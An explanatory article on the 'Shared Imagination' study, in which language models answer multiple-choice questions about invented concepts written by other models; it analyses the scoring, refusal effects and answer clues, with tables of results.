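# Why language models can answer each other's questions about invented concepts

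## How does the experiment with invented questions work?

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by four researchers at the software company Salesforce on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model makes up a multiple-choice question about something that does not exist and marks one option as correct. Other models then receive the question and its options, but nothing else the first model wrote. They pick the marked option much more often than they would by chance, a finding the researchers call "shared imagination".

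GPT-4 omni, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote one of the experiment's sample questions. It asks which event in the sky will announce the return of the sage Paulasha, as foretold in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith. The options are a convergence of five stars, a dance of solar serpents, an eclipse of twin moons and the rising of a blue comet. The Zorban faith does not exist, so no knowledge of religion could show which option is right, but GPT-4 omni still marked one as correct. If another model picks the same option, it cannot be because it knows the subject.

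### What a language model does

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks, and single letters. To write a reply, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. Answering a multiple-choice question works the same way. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a model writes "Answer: C", the letter is always a separate token, so choosing an option means choosing among four tokens.

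A setting called the sampling temperature controls how the program chooses a token. Suppose a model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 30, 26, 23 and 21 percent. At temperature 1 the program draws at random according to those probabilities, and A comes up about 30 times in 100. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token, so A comes up every time, even though A is only slightly more probable than B.

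Developers train such a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of books, web pages and computer code. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has no settled habit of answering questions, and it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as refining models for specific tasks after their actual training. Post-training usually includes training on instructions paired with good replies, followed by further adjustment towards the replies people prefer. The habit of politely declining a question also comes mostly from this stage. All the models in the main experiment had gone through both stages.

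### Writing the questions

Zhou and colleagues call the procedure imaginary question answering. A question model writes a question and names its answer, and then an answer model tries to answer the question. Any model can fill either role, and a model can also answer its own questions.

For a direct question, the question model gets a single instruction to write a hard multiple-choice question in a college subject, such as physics, about a concept that is "completely made up". The model must not mention that the concept is fictional and should "treat it as if it were real and widely accepted". A template sets the layout: the question, four options lettered A to D, and the letter of the correct option. The instruction contains no sample question because a sample might have steered every model towards the same style.

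A context question takes two steps. The researchers first ask the model to imagine that it is writing a textbook, invent a concept, and explain it in one paragraph as though it were real. A second message then asks for a multiple-choice question about the concept that a reader of the paragraph could answer. The rest of the wording is the same as for a direct question. Unlike a direct question, a context question is based on a text that makes one option correct, just as a novel can make it true that its hero has a brother. But the answer model never receives the paragraph.

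The template has the question model write the four options first and name the correct letter afterwards. When the model marks the answer to a direct question, its context therefore already contains the finished question and options, which is nearly all that the answer model will have later. This makes marking the answer and answering the question more alike than they might seem. The question model may also have favoured one answer from the start and built the options around it, and the procedure cannot distinguish the two cases. Either way, "intended answer" is a better term for the marked option than "correct answer", because no fact makes it correct.

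In one sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote a direct question about how "Quantum Resonance Voting" affected turnout in the 2028 US presidential election. The four options were that turnout rose sharply because people could vote in several parallel universes at once, rose with some worries about privacy, stayed the same, or fell because of technical problems in rural areas. *Shared Imagination*, the preprint of the same study (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), marks the parallel universes option in bold as the intended answer. A reader looking for the most sensible option would be unlikely to choose it.

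Other samples are less purely invented than the instruction required. Mistral Large asked which of four elements is most likely to undergo quantum tunneling to form a stable compound with a noble gas. The compound is doubtful, but quantum tunneling is real and light particles tunnel most readily, so anyone who knows this will lean towards hydrogen, one of the options. A context question by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, opens with two sentences of background on the "Fractal Permeability of Quark Nodes", which give the answer model a little context. Six printed samples are too few to show how common such cases are among the thousands of questions.

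### Putting them to another model

The answer model receives each question in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. Even when the same model writes and answers a question, it cannot see its earlier mark, and it receives the question the same way it would receive one from another model.

The researchers shuffle the four options before giving each question to the answer model. Otherwise, two models might agree just because the first tends to put its intended answer at B and the second tends to pick B when in doubt. Shuffling also makes the chance level exactly one quarter, since an answer model that always chose A, or followed any other rule that ignored what the options say, would pick the intended answer that often in the long run. Only one of the experiments keeps the original order, to find out what difference shuffling makes.

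The answer model receives a short instruction to answer the question, be concise, "give the answer only", and write the word "Answer" followed by a letter from A to D. The instruction contains no hint that the concept might be invented and no option for saying so. Some models refuse anyway, apologising and saying that the question seems to be about a fictional concept instead of giving a letter.

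The question model runs at temperature 1 because the same instruction has to produce twenty different questions on each subject, and at temperature 0 it would produce nearly the same question every time. The answer model runs at temperature 0, so its reply is always its most probable one.

At temperature 0, an answer model picks the option it ranks first, however slight its preference. A high score therefore shows that answer models often rank the intended answer first, but not that they strongly prefer it. At temperature 1, the question model's choice of which option to mark as correct is partly random. If it gives one option a probability of 60 percent when marking, it will mark a different option four times in ten, and even an exact copy of it that always picked the most likely option would miss the marked answer that often.

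### Counting the matches

Every reply falls into one of three groups: the answer model picks the intended answer, picks another option, or refuses. Write N for the number of questions, R for the number of refusals and M for the number of replies that match the intended answer. Zhou and colleagues compute two figures from these:

correctness rate = M / (N − R)

answering rate = (N − R) / N

The answering rate is the share of questions that the answer model answers. The correctness rate is the share of those answered questions on which it picks the intended answer.

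If an answer model refuses 4 of 20 questions and matches the intended answer on 9, its answering rate is 16/20, or 80 percent, and its correctness rate is 9/16, or about 56 percent. Blind guessing on the 16 answered questions would have produced about 4 matches. Multiplying the two rates gives 9/20, or 45 percent, the share of matches among all the questions asked.

The correctness rate therefore excludes refusals. A model that declines half of the questions is scored only on the other half, which may not be typical. If it tends to refuse the most outlandish questions and answer the ones that sound like a real textbook, its score describes only the second kind. Comparing a model that often refuses with one that answers everything is therefore slightly unfair, so the correctness rate should be read alongside the share of questions each model answers.

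### The size of the experiment

The experiment used thirteen models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 omni; Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large; and Meta's Llama 3 in 8B and 70B versions. (7B means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the scores reflect that generation. Their developers have since released much stronger ones.

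Each of the 13 models wrote 20 direct and 20 context questions on each of 17 college subjects, for a total of 13 × 17 × 40 = 8,840 questions. The subjects include mathematics, chemistry, accounting, law, literature and religion. Zhou and colleagues took the idea for the list from MMLU, a widely used test of models' factual knowledge. All 13 models then answered every question, including their own, which produced 114,920 replies.

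The 13 question models and 13 answer models form 169 pairings, and each pairing has one correctness rate for 340 direct questions and another for 340 context questions. Someone guessing on 340 questions would average 85 matches and would get between about 69 and 101 of them 95 percent of the time, a correctness rate of 20 to 30 percent. The actual averages were 54 percent for direct questions and 86 percent for context questions, so far above that range that luck is unlikely to explain them. A single subject within a single pairing has only 20 questions of each kind, so a difference of ten points at that level means very little.

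### Matching the question model, or matching each other

The correctness rate measures how often an answer model chooses the answer that the question model marked as correct. It doesn't measure how often answer models agree with each other. Suppose that GPT-4 omni had marked the blue comet as the herald of Paulasha's return and that every answer model chose the twin moons. The answer models would agree perfectly, but the correctness rate on that question would be zero.

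Other researchers have measured agreement between answer models directly, using ordinary questions with real answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where both models of a pair were wrong. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed about 60 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

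Kim and Garg's team had good reason to leave out the right answers, since two models that know a subject well will agree on most questions just by both being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) shows that two models with 90 percent accuracy each, and no other connection, will agree on at least 81 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

The same arithmetic applies when the intended answer is a model's invention rather than a fact. If two answer models each match the intended answer on 90 percent of the Zorban questions and others like them, they must often match each other, and that agreement needs no separate explanation. However, agreement between answer models does not imply that they match the intended answer. They could all strongly favor twin moons, for whatever reason, and still do no better than chance at picking the options the question model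 marked as correct. The experiment's result to explain is therefore why an answer model tends to pick the option that the question model marked.

A measure like Kim and Garg's could also be used here. It would count how often two answer models chose the same option when both missed the intended answer, again with a third as the chance level. The correctness rate counts all of those cases simply as misses. Outsiders would need the individual replies to do this count. Zhou and colleagues promise on their project page that additional materials will be available soon, but don't say what these will include.

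## How often do models pick the answer another model had in mind?

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, answer models picked the intended answer to 54 percent of direct questions and 86 percent of context questions. All 169 pairings scored well above the chance level of 25 percent on both kinds of question. The lowest rate was 39 percent, for Mistral 7B answering Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct questions. The highest was 96 percent, which four models reached on GPT-3.5's context questions.

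### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some of those matches are luck, and exam designers have an old formula for removing luck from a score. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the reasoning behind it. Suppose a student either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. With four options, three wrong guesses come with one lucky hit on average, so the examiner subtracts a third of a point for every wrong answer. If r is the correctness rate, the corrected rate is

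r − (1 − r)/3 = (r − 25%) / 75%

On a scale where 0 means blind guessing and 100 means a match every time, the models score about 39 (29/75) on direct questions and about 81 (61/75) on context questions.

The corrected score of 39 percent on direct questions could come from the answer model knowing the intended option on two questions in five or from weak hints on nearly all of them, and the averages can't separate the two. Reading it as the share of questions on which the model knew the intended option assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls this assumption "usually totally implausible". A model that ruled out two options on every question and picked at random between the other two would score 50 percent, or 33 percent after the correction, without ever knowing which option was intended.

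### Thirteen models answering thirteen models

The table below gives the correctness rate, in percent, for every pairing on direct questions. Each row is an answer model and each column is a question model. The columns list the same thirteen models in the same order as the rows, with their names abbreviated. Bold figures are for models answering their own questions.

| Answer model | G3.5 | G4 | G4T | G4o | C3H | C3S | C3O | C3.5S | M7 | Mx | ML | L8 | L70 | Mean |
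|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **55** | 55 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 44 | 48 | 41 | 55 | 58 | 64 | 48 | 43 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 57 | **62** | 61 | 53 | 55 | 50 | 58 | 46 | 56 | 62 | 71 | 54 | 49 | 56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53 | 60 | **64** | 54 | 50 | 50 | 57 | 46 | 57 | 58 | 66 | 46 | 42 | 54 |
| GPT-4 omni | 54 | 61 | 56 | **58** | 52 | 52 | 59 | 50 | 55 | 59 | 71 | 49 | 50 | 56 |
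| Claude 3 Haiku | 50 | 54 | 54 | 52 | **53** | 53 | 50 | 48 | 56 | 56 | 67 | 54 | 44 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 | 55 | 59 | 48 | 51 | **51** | 52 | 48 | 55 | 56 | 61 | 46 | 43 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61 | 58 | 69 | 69 | 68 | 59 | **57** | 55 | 55 | 61 | 68 | 51 | 49 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 62 | 58 | 54 | 55 | 51 | 57 | **51** | 56 | 57 | 68 | 48 | 47 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 48 | 53 | 45 | 44 | 43 | 47 | 39 | **58** | 52 | 63 | 51 | 40 | 49 |
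| Mixtral 8x7B | 55 | 57 | 50 | 45 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 45 | 58 | **60** | 60 | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | 50 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 51 | 49 | 52 | 46 | 56 | 58 | **72** | 51 | 47 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55 | 54 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 49 | 49 | 41 | 52 | 58 | 66 | **52** | 47 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 55 | 58 | 55 | 52 | 51 | 55 | 51 | 57 | 60 | 67 | 52 | **49** | 55 |
| Mean | 54 | 57 | 57 | 53 | 51 | 50 | 53 | 47 | 56 | 58 | 66 | 50 | 45 | 54 |

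Each cell in the table is based on at most 340 questions. At a rate of 54 percent, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 340), or 2.7 percentage points, so a single cell could be about 5 points too high or too low. At 86 percent, the typical rate for context questions, the error could be about 4 points. A difference as small as that between 52 and 55 percent may well be due to chance.

How often models pick the intended answer depends more on which model wrote the question than on which model answers it. The column means range from 45 percent for Llama 3 70B's questions to 66 percent for Mistral Large's, while the row means range only from 49 to 60 percent. Context questions show the same pattern. Their column means range from 76 percent, again for Llama 3 70B's questions, to 95 percent for GPT-3.5's, and their row means range from 79 to 90 percent.

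Eleven of the thirteen models scored higher on Mistral Large's direct questions than on any other model's. This may be because its questions are less fictional than they should be, like the one about quantum tunneling and noble gases, so models can use real knowledge to answer them. Answer models also refused the three Mistral models' questions least often, answering 91 to 95 percent of them, compared with 80 to 90 percent for the other ten question models. But real knowledge wouldn't fully explain Mistral Large's result, because scores on the two smaller Mistral models' questions should then have been about as high, and they were only 56 and 58 percent.

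### How much does it help to answer one's own questions?

A fair comparison between models has to account for both how good the answer model is in general and how easy the question model's questions are. Llama 3 70B picked the intended answer on 49 percent of its own questions, which is lower than its score on any other model's questions. But every model scored low on these questions, and only GPT-4 omni did better, at 50 percent, so the low score doesn't show that Llama 3 70B is especially bad at predicting itself.

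Averaging over all thirteen models does this for a model's own questions, since each model then counts once as an answer model and once as a question model. Zhou and colleagues do not print such averages, but they follow from the rounded cells of the published tables:

| Who wrote the question? | Pairings | Direct | Direct, corrected | Context | Context, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer model itself | 13 | 57% | 43% | 87% | 83% |
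| Another model from the same developer | 32 | 55% | 40% | 88% | 84% |
| A model from a different developer | 124 | 53% | 37% | 86% | 81% |

On direct questions, a model has an advantage of about 4 points when answering its own questions rather than those of other developers' models. This is probably not noise, because the own-model average pools up to 4,420 replies, with a margin of roughly 1.5 points, and nearly every model contributes to the advantage. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, averages 54 percent as an answer model. Its questions are 3 points easier than average, so its expected score on them is about 57 percent, but it scored 64. Twelve of the thirteen models, all except Claude 3 Opus, beat their expected scores, by varying amounts.

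The advantage from sharing a developer is even smaller. It falls from nearly 2 points to little more than 1 after adjusting for how well each model answers and how easy each model's questions are, and it disappears among OpenAI's four models. On context questions, models scored slightly higher on questions by their developer's other models than on their own questions. This is because OpenAI's models, whose context questions were among the easiest, make up 12 of the 32 same-developer pairings.

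On direct questions, models score 32 points above the chance level of 25 percent when answering themselves, and 28 points above it when answering a model from another developer. Almost nine tenths of the effect therefore remains when the developers differ. If models succeeded mainly by recognising their own habits, their scores on other models' questions would fall back towards 25 percent. Anything peculiar to one company, such as its private training data or its house style for assistants, can explain little more than a tenth of the effect. The rest has to come from something the four developers have in common, or from clues in the questions that any competent reader could use.

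When a model that wrote a direct question answers it afresh, it picks the answer it originally marked only 57 percent of the time, because it marked that answer with some randomness and now sees the options in a new order. A different model picks the marked answer 53 percent of the time, which is close to the rate for the model that wrote the question.

Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer had a similarly weak effect on models' agreement on real exam questions. Among 71 models, agreement on wrong answers was 60 percent, and sharing a developer added only 2.2 points after adjusting for accuracy. In a second set of 349 models, agreement averaged 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance, and sharing a developer added 6.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Zhou and colleagues' results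 suggest a similar pattern, with Mistral 7B averaging 79 percent on context questions and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaging 90 percent.

### What refusals do to the scores

Claude 3 Opus has the highest mean correctness rate in the table, 60 percent, but it answered only 44 percent of the direct questions, and the rate excludes those it refused. Out of all the questions, Opus matched the intended answer on about 26 percent, while GPT-4 omni, which refused almost none, matched on 56 percent. If Opus had guessed at random on every question it refused, its score would have been about 40 percent.

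Opus's lead over other models is largest on the question sets where it refused most often. It answered 21 percent of GPT-4 omni's questions, 22 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's and 29 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's, and on those three sets it scored 12 to 17 points above the average answer model. On the three Mistral models' questions, of which it answered between 62 and 77 percent, it scored within 3 points of the average. This is consistent with Opus refusing the questions whose answers were hardest to predict. However, Opus also refused about two thirds of the questions by GPT-4 and the two Llama models, and there it scored only slightly above average. Its scores are also less precise on the sets it mostly refused. Its 69 percent on GPT-4 omni's questions is based on about 70 answers and has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

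The overall average of 54 percent doesn't depend on refusals, however. Four answer models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 omni and Claude 3 Haiku) answered nearly every direct question, and their scores average 53 percent. Refusals hardly matter on context questions, because Opus answered 87 percent of them and every other model answered at least 97 percent.

GPT-4 allows a more direct test, because a small change of wording made it answer most of the questions it had refused. With the standard instruction, it answered 75 percent of direct questions and matched the intended answer on 56 percent of those. With a second instruction, which asked for the letter of the best option and said that no explanation was needed, it answered 96 percent and matched the intended answer on 54 percent of those. If its other answers stayed the same, GPT-4 matched the intended answer on about 47 percent of the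 additional questions it answered. Those questions were somewhat harder, but GPT-4 still did far better than chance on them. Opus, which refused many more questions, did not take this test.

### Differences between subjects

Results on direct questions also varied widely by subject. Models picked the intended answer on 38 percent of questions in mathematics, 39 percent in physics and 41 percent in chemistry, compared with 65 percent in sociology and 64 percent in both psychology and philosophy. Each subject has 260 direct questions, so a gap of more than 20 points is well beyond sampling error.

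For context questions the range was narrower, from 75 percent in history to 94 percent in marketing. Mathematics was again near the bottom, at 79 percent, but physics rose to 85 percent, so a subject that is hard for one kind of question is not always hard for the other. History questions often depend on a particular name or event, and an invented name may give a reader fewer clues than an invented theory of consumer behaviour. This might explain the low figure for history, though Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

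### Other instructions and step-by-step reasoning

To check whether this result depended on the wording of the instructions, Zhou and colleagues gave the four GPT models every question again with three other instructions, all of which asked for a choice without an explanation. The four models' average stayed at 54 percent on direct questions and 87 percent on context questions with every wording. No individual model's average on direct questions moved by more than 3 points.

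Another instruction was to think through the question step by step in a paragraph before giving a letter. This made almost no difference, although having to argue for an option could have exposed the lack of grounds for any of them. The average was 53 percent on direct questions and 86 percent on context questions. GPT-4 omni changed most, from 56 to 53 percent on direct questions, and GPT-4 stayed at 56. The agreement evidently doesn't depend on the models answering immediately and without explanation.

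These checks covered only OpenAI's models, so Claude, Mistral and Llama models may not be equally insensitive to wording. A paragraph of reasoning from GPT-4 is also no substitute for testing a modern reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, including reasoning models, Gemini and Qwen. Zhou and colleagues do not appear to have released the data and code they promised in their journal article.

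Newer models still invent some of the same things. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines programming assistants that recommend software packages that do not exist. It measures the overlap between two models by dividing the number of invented names that both produced by the number that either produced. The average overlap was 22 percent. The highest was 34 percent, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies and shared 344 of 1,005 names. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlapped by only 18 percent, almost the lowest figure. Here too, models from the same developer were not always more similar. But package names follow conventions that any programmer would know, and the study could not establish whether the overlap came from shared training data or from similar ways of forming names.

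Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to deal with refusals, which vary widely between models. *PhantomBench* (2026) measures how often models make something up when asked about terms and entities that do not exist. Google's Gemma 3 did so 73 percent of the time, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 7 percent. Asking for a single letter may well produce more answers than that, since the older Llama 3 8B answered 89 percent of Zhou and colleagues' direct questions. If it doesn't, the correctness rate for a model like Qwen 2.5 would cover only the few invented questions it answered.

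## Can the intended option be guessed from the way the question is written?

Teachers use a quiz made of nonsense words to show how a badly written question can give away its answer. The first item reads "The purpose of the cluss in furmpaling is to remove", and the options are cluss-prags, tremalis, cloughs and plumots. Only cluss-prags repeats the word "cluss", so it is the best guess. In another item, the fribbled breg will "minter best with an" derst, morst, sortar or ignu, and only "ignu" can follow "an". Another item asks what is always present when someone gruves trossels. The options are "rint and vost", "vost", "shum and vost" and "vost and plone". Vost appears in all four, so it must be present whichever option is right, and the answer is "vost" alone.

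A careful reader can therefore sometimes find the intended answer to a question about something that doesn't exist. If the questions about invented concepts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment contain similar clues, a model could pick the intended answer just by being good at taking tests.

The quiz is decades older than chatbots. *Nonsense Quiz* (Laws, 1986) reposts an online discussion from September 1981 in which Charlie Harris of Bell Labs shared it. Harris got it from his colleague Joseph Kruskal, who got it from Clyde Kruskal at New York University's Courant Institute. Clyde Kruskal got it from Jerome Berkowitz, also at Courant, who was out of town, and the quiz was not traced further. A sister version about "grunge prowkers" has the same kinds of clue in the same order. *MCQ theory for Multiple Choice Questions*, a page on the medical education site LITFL, tentatively credits the sister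 version to Nora Mogey, Phil Race and Roger Lewis in the 1980s, but the site never found the original. If that date is right, they probably adapted an older quiz, since the cluss version had already passed through several people by 1981. Missouri State University's *Pop Quiz* is a classroom handout of the cluss version.

Clues can also conflict. One item asks when trassig is true, and the readers in 1981 disagreed about the answer. John Hobson chose "lusps trasses the vom" because "trasses" resembles "trassig". Mary Shaw chose "the viskal flans, if the viskal is donwil or zortil" because it stands out from the others and has a qualifying clause. Karen Kolling agreed with Shaw, but because that answer makes the letters of the right options run a, b, c, d and then start again. The final item consists of only four letters, and the pattern gives the answer d.

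### How well did people guess?

Zhou and colleagues looked for clues in the invented questions by trying to answer some themselves. They drew 10 direct and 10 context questions at random from each of the 17 subjects, shuffled the 340 questions together without labels, and guessed as rationally as they could. They picked the intended answer on 35 percent of direct questions and 55 percent of context questions, while the models averaged 54 and 86 percent on the full set.

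With 170 questions of each kind, the authors' scores have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Even allowing for that, both scores are above chance (25 percent), so the questions contain clues that people can use. The authors' guesses scored 10 points above chance on direct questions, about a third of the models' 29, and 30 points above chance on context questions, about half of the models' 61.

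The authors describe four clues they noticed:

- **Repeated term.** One question begins with a company that has a high rate of "Flibulation". Only one option mentions Flibulation, and it is the intended answer.
- **Shared word parts.** A question about "nucleocytokinesis" has one option containing the word "cytoplasm", and no other option shares any part of the invented word.
- **Tone.** Questions tend to describe their concept in neutral or positive terms, so a reader can often rule out options that sound negative. The reverse holds when the question contains a "not". Claude 3 Sonnet asked which factor does not help a story resonate with readers, and the intended answer, adherence to established literary conventions, is the least positive option.
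- **Matching meaning.** One question asks which phenomenon reduces the strength of correlations in entangled quantum systems. The options are superposition decay, interference enhancement, entanglement dampening and entanglement creation. Enhancement and creation don't reduce anything, which leaves two options.

The question about Quantum Resonance Voting, described earlier, shows how these clues can mislead. The option about quantum entanglement and privacy is the longest and the only one that repeats the word "quantum", so two clues point to it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's intended answer was the one about parallel universes, which has the most enthusiastic tone.

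The gap between people and models is only weak evidence that the models used something other than clues. The people guessing were the paper's authors, who weren't experts in the 17 subjects or trained test-takers, and they could easily have missed patterns that a program would detect. Someone who practised on a few hundred questions and learned the intended answer after each one might do much better. The results for single subjects are also too noisy to be useful. The authors matched the intended answer on 1 of 10 direct questions in psychology, where the models averaged 64 percent, but on 7 of 10 in literature, where the models averaged 63 percent.

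### Length, predictability and order

The correct option in a multiple-choice question is often the longest, because the writer adds details to make it strictly true. Zhou and colleagues ranked each question's options by number of characters. In direct questions, the intended answer was about equally likely to have any rank, though it was slightly more often the longest. In context questions, it was the longest more than half the time for most question models. Always choosing the longest option would score over 50 percent on those models' context questions, which is at least two fifths of the way from chance to 86 percent. The paper's summary table lists this clue only for direct questions, but the text and chart show that it is much stronger in context questions.

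The researchers also tested whether the intended answer was the most predictable one. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after everything that comes before it. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Zhou and colleagues gave a model each question without its options, computed the perplexity of each option as a possible reply, and picked the option with the lowest. They could do this only with four models whose token probabilities were available. The table compares the results with the same models' ordinary answers, which they gave after seeing all four options:

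| Model | Direct, most predictable option | Direct, ordinary answer | Context, most predictable option | Context, ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 49% | 56% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 50% | 55% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 52% | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 55% | 54% | 88% |

Choosing the most predictable option gave the intended answer about as often as the authors' own guesses did. Llama 3 8B scored lowest of the four models with this method on context questions, but it scored higher than both Mistral models when answering normally. Showing a model the options side by side evidently helps, perhaps because it can then compare them.

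Perplexity is a crude measure of how well an option fits a question, because an option made of common words can have a low perplexity even if it fits badly. A better measure would compare each option's probability with and without the question. Perplexity may also partly measure length, since it averages over tokens and the later words of a long option are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. If so, the length and predictability tests partly rely on the same clue.

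The order of the options is another possible clue, which the main experiment removed by shuffling them. When Zhou and colleagues kept the question model's original order, the correctness rate on direct questions rose by an average of 8 points for models answering their own questions and about 2 points for models answering each other's. The gain on a model's own questions ranged from 3 points for Mistral Large to 12 for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On context questions, the average gain over all pairings was about 1 point.

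Zhou and colleagues infer from this that models share "complex and hidden rules" for the correct choice. But the effect could also arise if a model simply favours the same letter when marking the correct option and when guessing, since it would then gain most on its own questions. Counting how often each question model marked each letter as correct would help to test this.

### Would several clues together be enough?

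Zhou and colleagues conclude that no simple clue adequately explains the high scores. Their results support this for each clue they measured on its own, but they did not test whether the clues explain the scores when combined, as a test-taker would combine them.

Combining a few crude clues helps less than one might expect. Suppose each clue points to the intended answer half the time and otherwise to one of the three wrong options at random, independently of the other clues. Two clues are then no better than one. They point to the same option on a third of questions, and that option is right 75 percent of the time. On the other two thirds, each clue is right only 37.5 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is still 50 percent. Choosing the option that the most clues point to, and breaking ties at random, gives 58 percent with three clues, 64 percent with four and 67 percent with five.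 That is still far below 86 percent, and real clues overlap, which would usually make combining them less useful.

A clue can be more reliable on some questions than on others. An option's length is a weak clue if it is one letter longer than the others, but may be a strong one if it is twice as long. A repeated term such as Flibulation may be uncommon but almost decisive when it appears. Suppose that a clue of this kind appears in 40 percent of questions and is right on 90 percent of them, and that a test-taker has a 50 percent chance on the rest. The test-taker's expected score is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66 percent. Another equally reliable clue that covers half of the remaining questions would raise it to 78 percent. These numbers are made up, but they show why testing each clue separately cannot rule out that many clues together explain the score.

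Direct questions are harder to explain this way, because the clues that Zhou and colleagues measured are much weaker there. The longest option is barely more likely than the others to be the intended answer, and the most predictable option is the intended answer only a third of the time. If clues account for the 54 percent, they are probably mostly ones the researchers did not measure, such as how an option's meaning relates to the question's.

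### Answering without seeing the question

Models can often answer real multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to find the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39 percent on MMLU questions that were not used in training, where chance is 25 percent.

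Qwen3-4B did better on tests where language models had written some or all of the options. It scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, where chance is 10 percent. The options include extra wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3-4B scored 61 percent on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the questions and all the options from a document. This test is the closest parallel to context questions, which a model also writes from a text.

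Some of the giveaways would also work in the nonsense quiz. In one MMLU-Pro question about cells, the correct option lists six components and every other option lists three. In another question, the correct option is "0" with no units, while all the others have units.

These scores are for a model trained to look for clues in the options, and an ordinary model may find fewer. When Chandak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose among MMLU-Pro's options without this training, it scored 23 percent instead of 41. The 23 percent figure is the fairer comparison for the models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which had no such training on invented questions. Even a model that can use clues when it sees only the options may not use them when it also sees the question.

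*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal tests, found that the options did not give the answer away in the four-option questions of a benchmark called LEXam. This was because of how the options were written, not the legal subject matter.

More recent models can do well from the options alone without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three tests. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56 percent on ARC, a test of school science. Reasoning before answering improved scores in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

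Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC questions from three of the models to see how they chose answers without seeing the question. Some of the reasoning relied on superficial clues, such as an option being the "messiest" number. The models also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. Their guesses at the question matched the real one 83 percent of the time when they picked the right option, but only 9 percent of the time when they picked a wrong one. The researchers treat the written reasoning as tentative evidence because it doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

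A high score from the options alone therefore doesn't prove that a test is full of superficial clues. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes such clues from cases where models can infer the question from the options. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. The toolkit counts a shortcut only if the models' majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models could answer 83 percent of questions from the options, but only 6 percent counted as shortcuts. The 6 percent is an estimate, because GPT-5 judges whether the questions match, and it agreed with human annotators in 82 percent of cases.

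*BenchMarker*'s results on model-written options are also less clear than those of Chandak and colleagues. It found shortcuts in 12 percent of the questions in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but the figures are hard to compare because a lucky guess is much less likely with MMLU-Pro's ten options than with MMLU's four. It also flagged implausible wrong options, which are easier to rule out, in 17 percent of MMLU-Pro's questions, compared with 7 percent of MMLU's.

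Some of these strategies would not work on invented questions. A model cannot recall facts about the Zorban faith or know that a statement about it is false. It might still guess from the four options that the question is about an omen in the sky, but it would have no fact to help it choose between the omens. If it chose the intended one, its success would need the same explanation as success on the full question.

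### The missing controls

Zhou and colleagues never showed the models the options without the question. This test would be easy to run, since the questions already exist and each answer is a single letter. The researchers could remove the question, shuffle the options as before, and compare the new scores with 54 and 86 percent.

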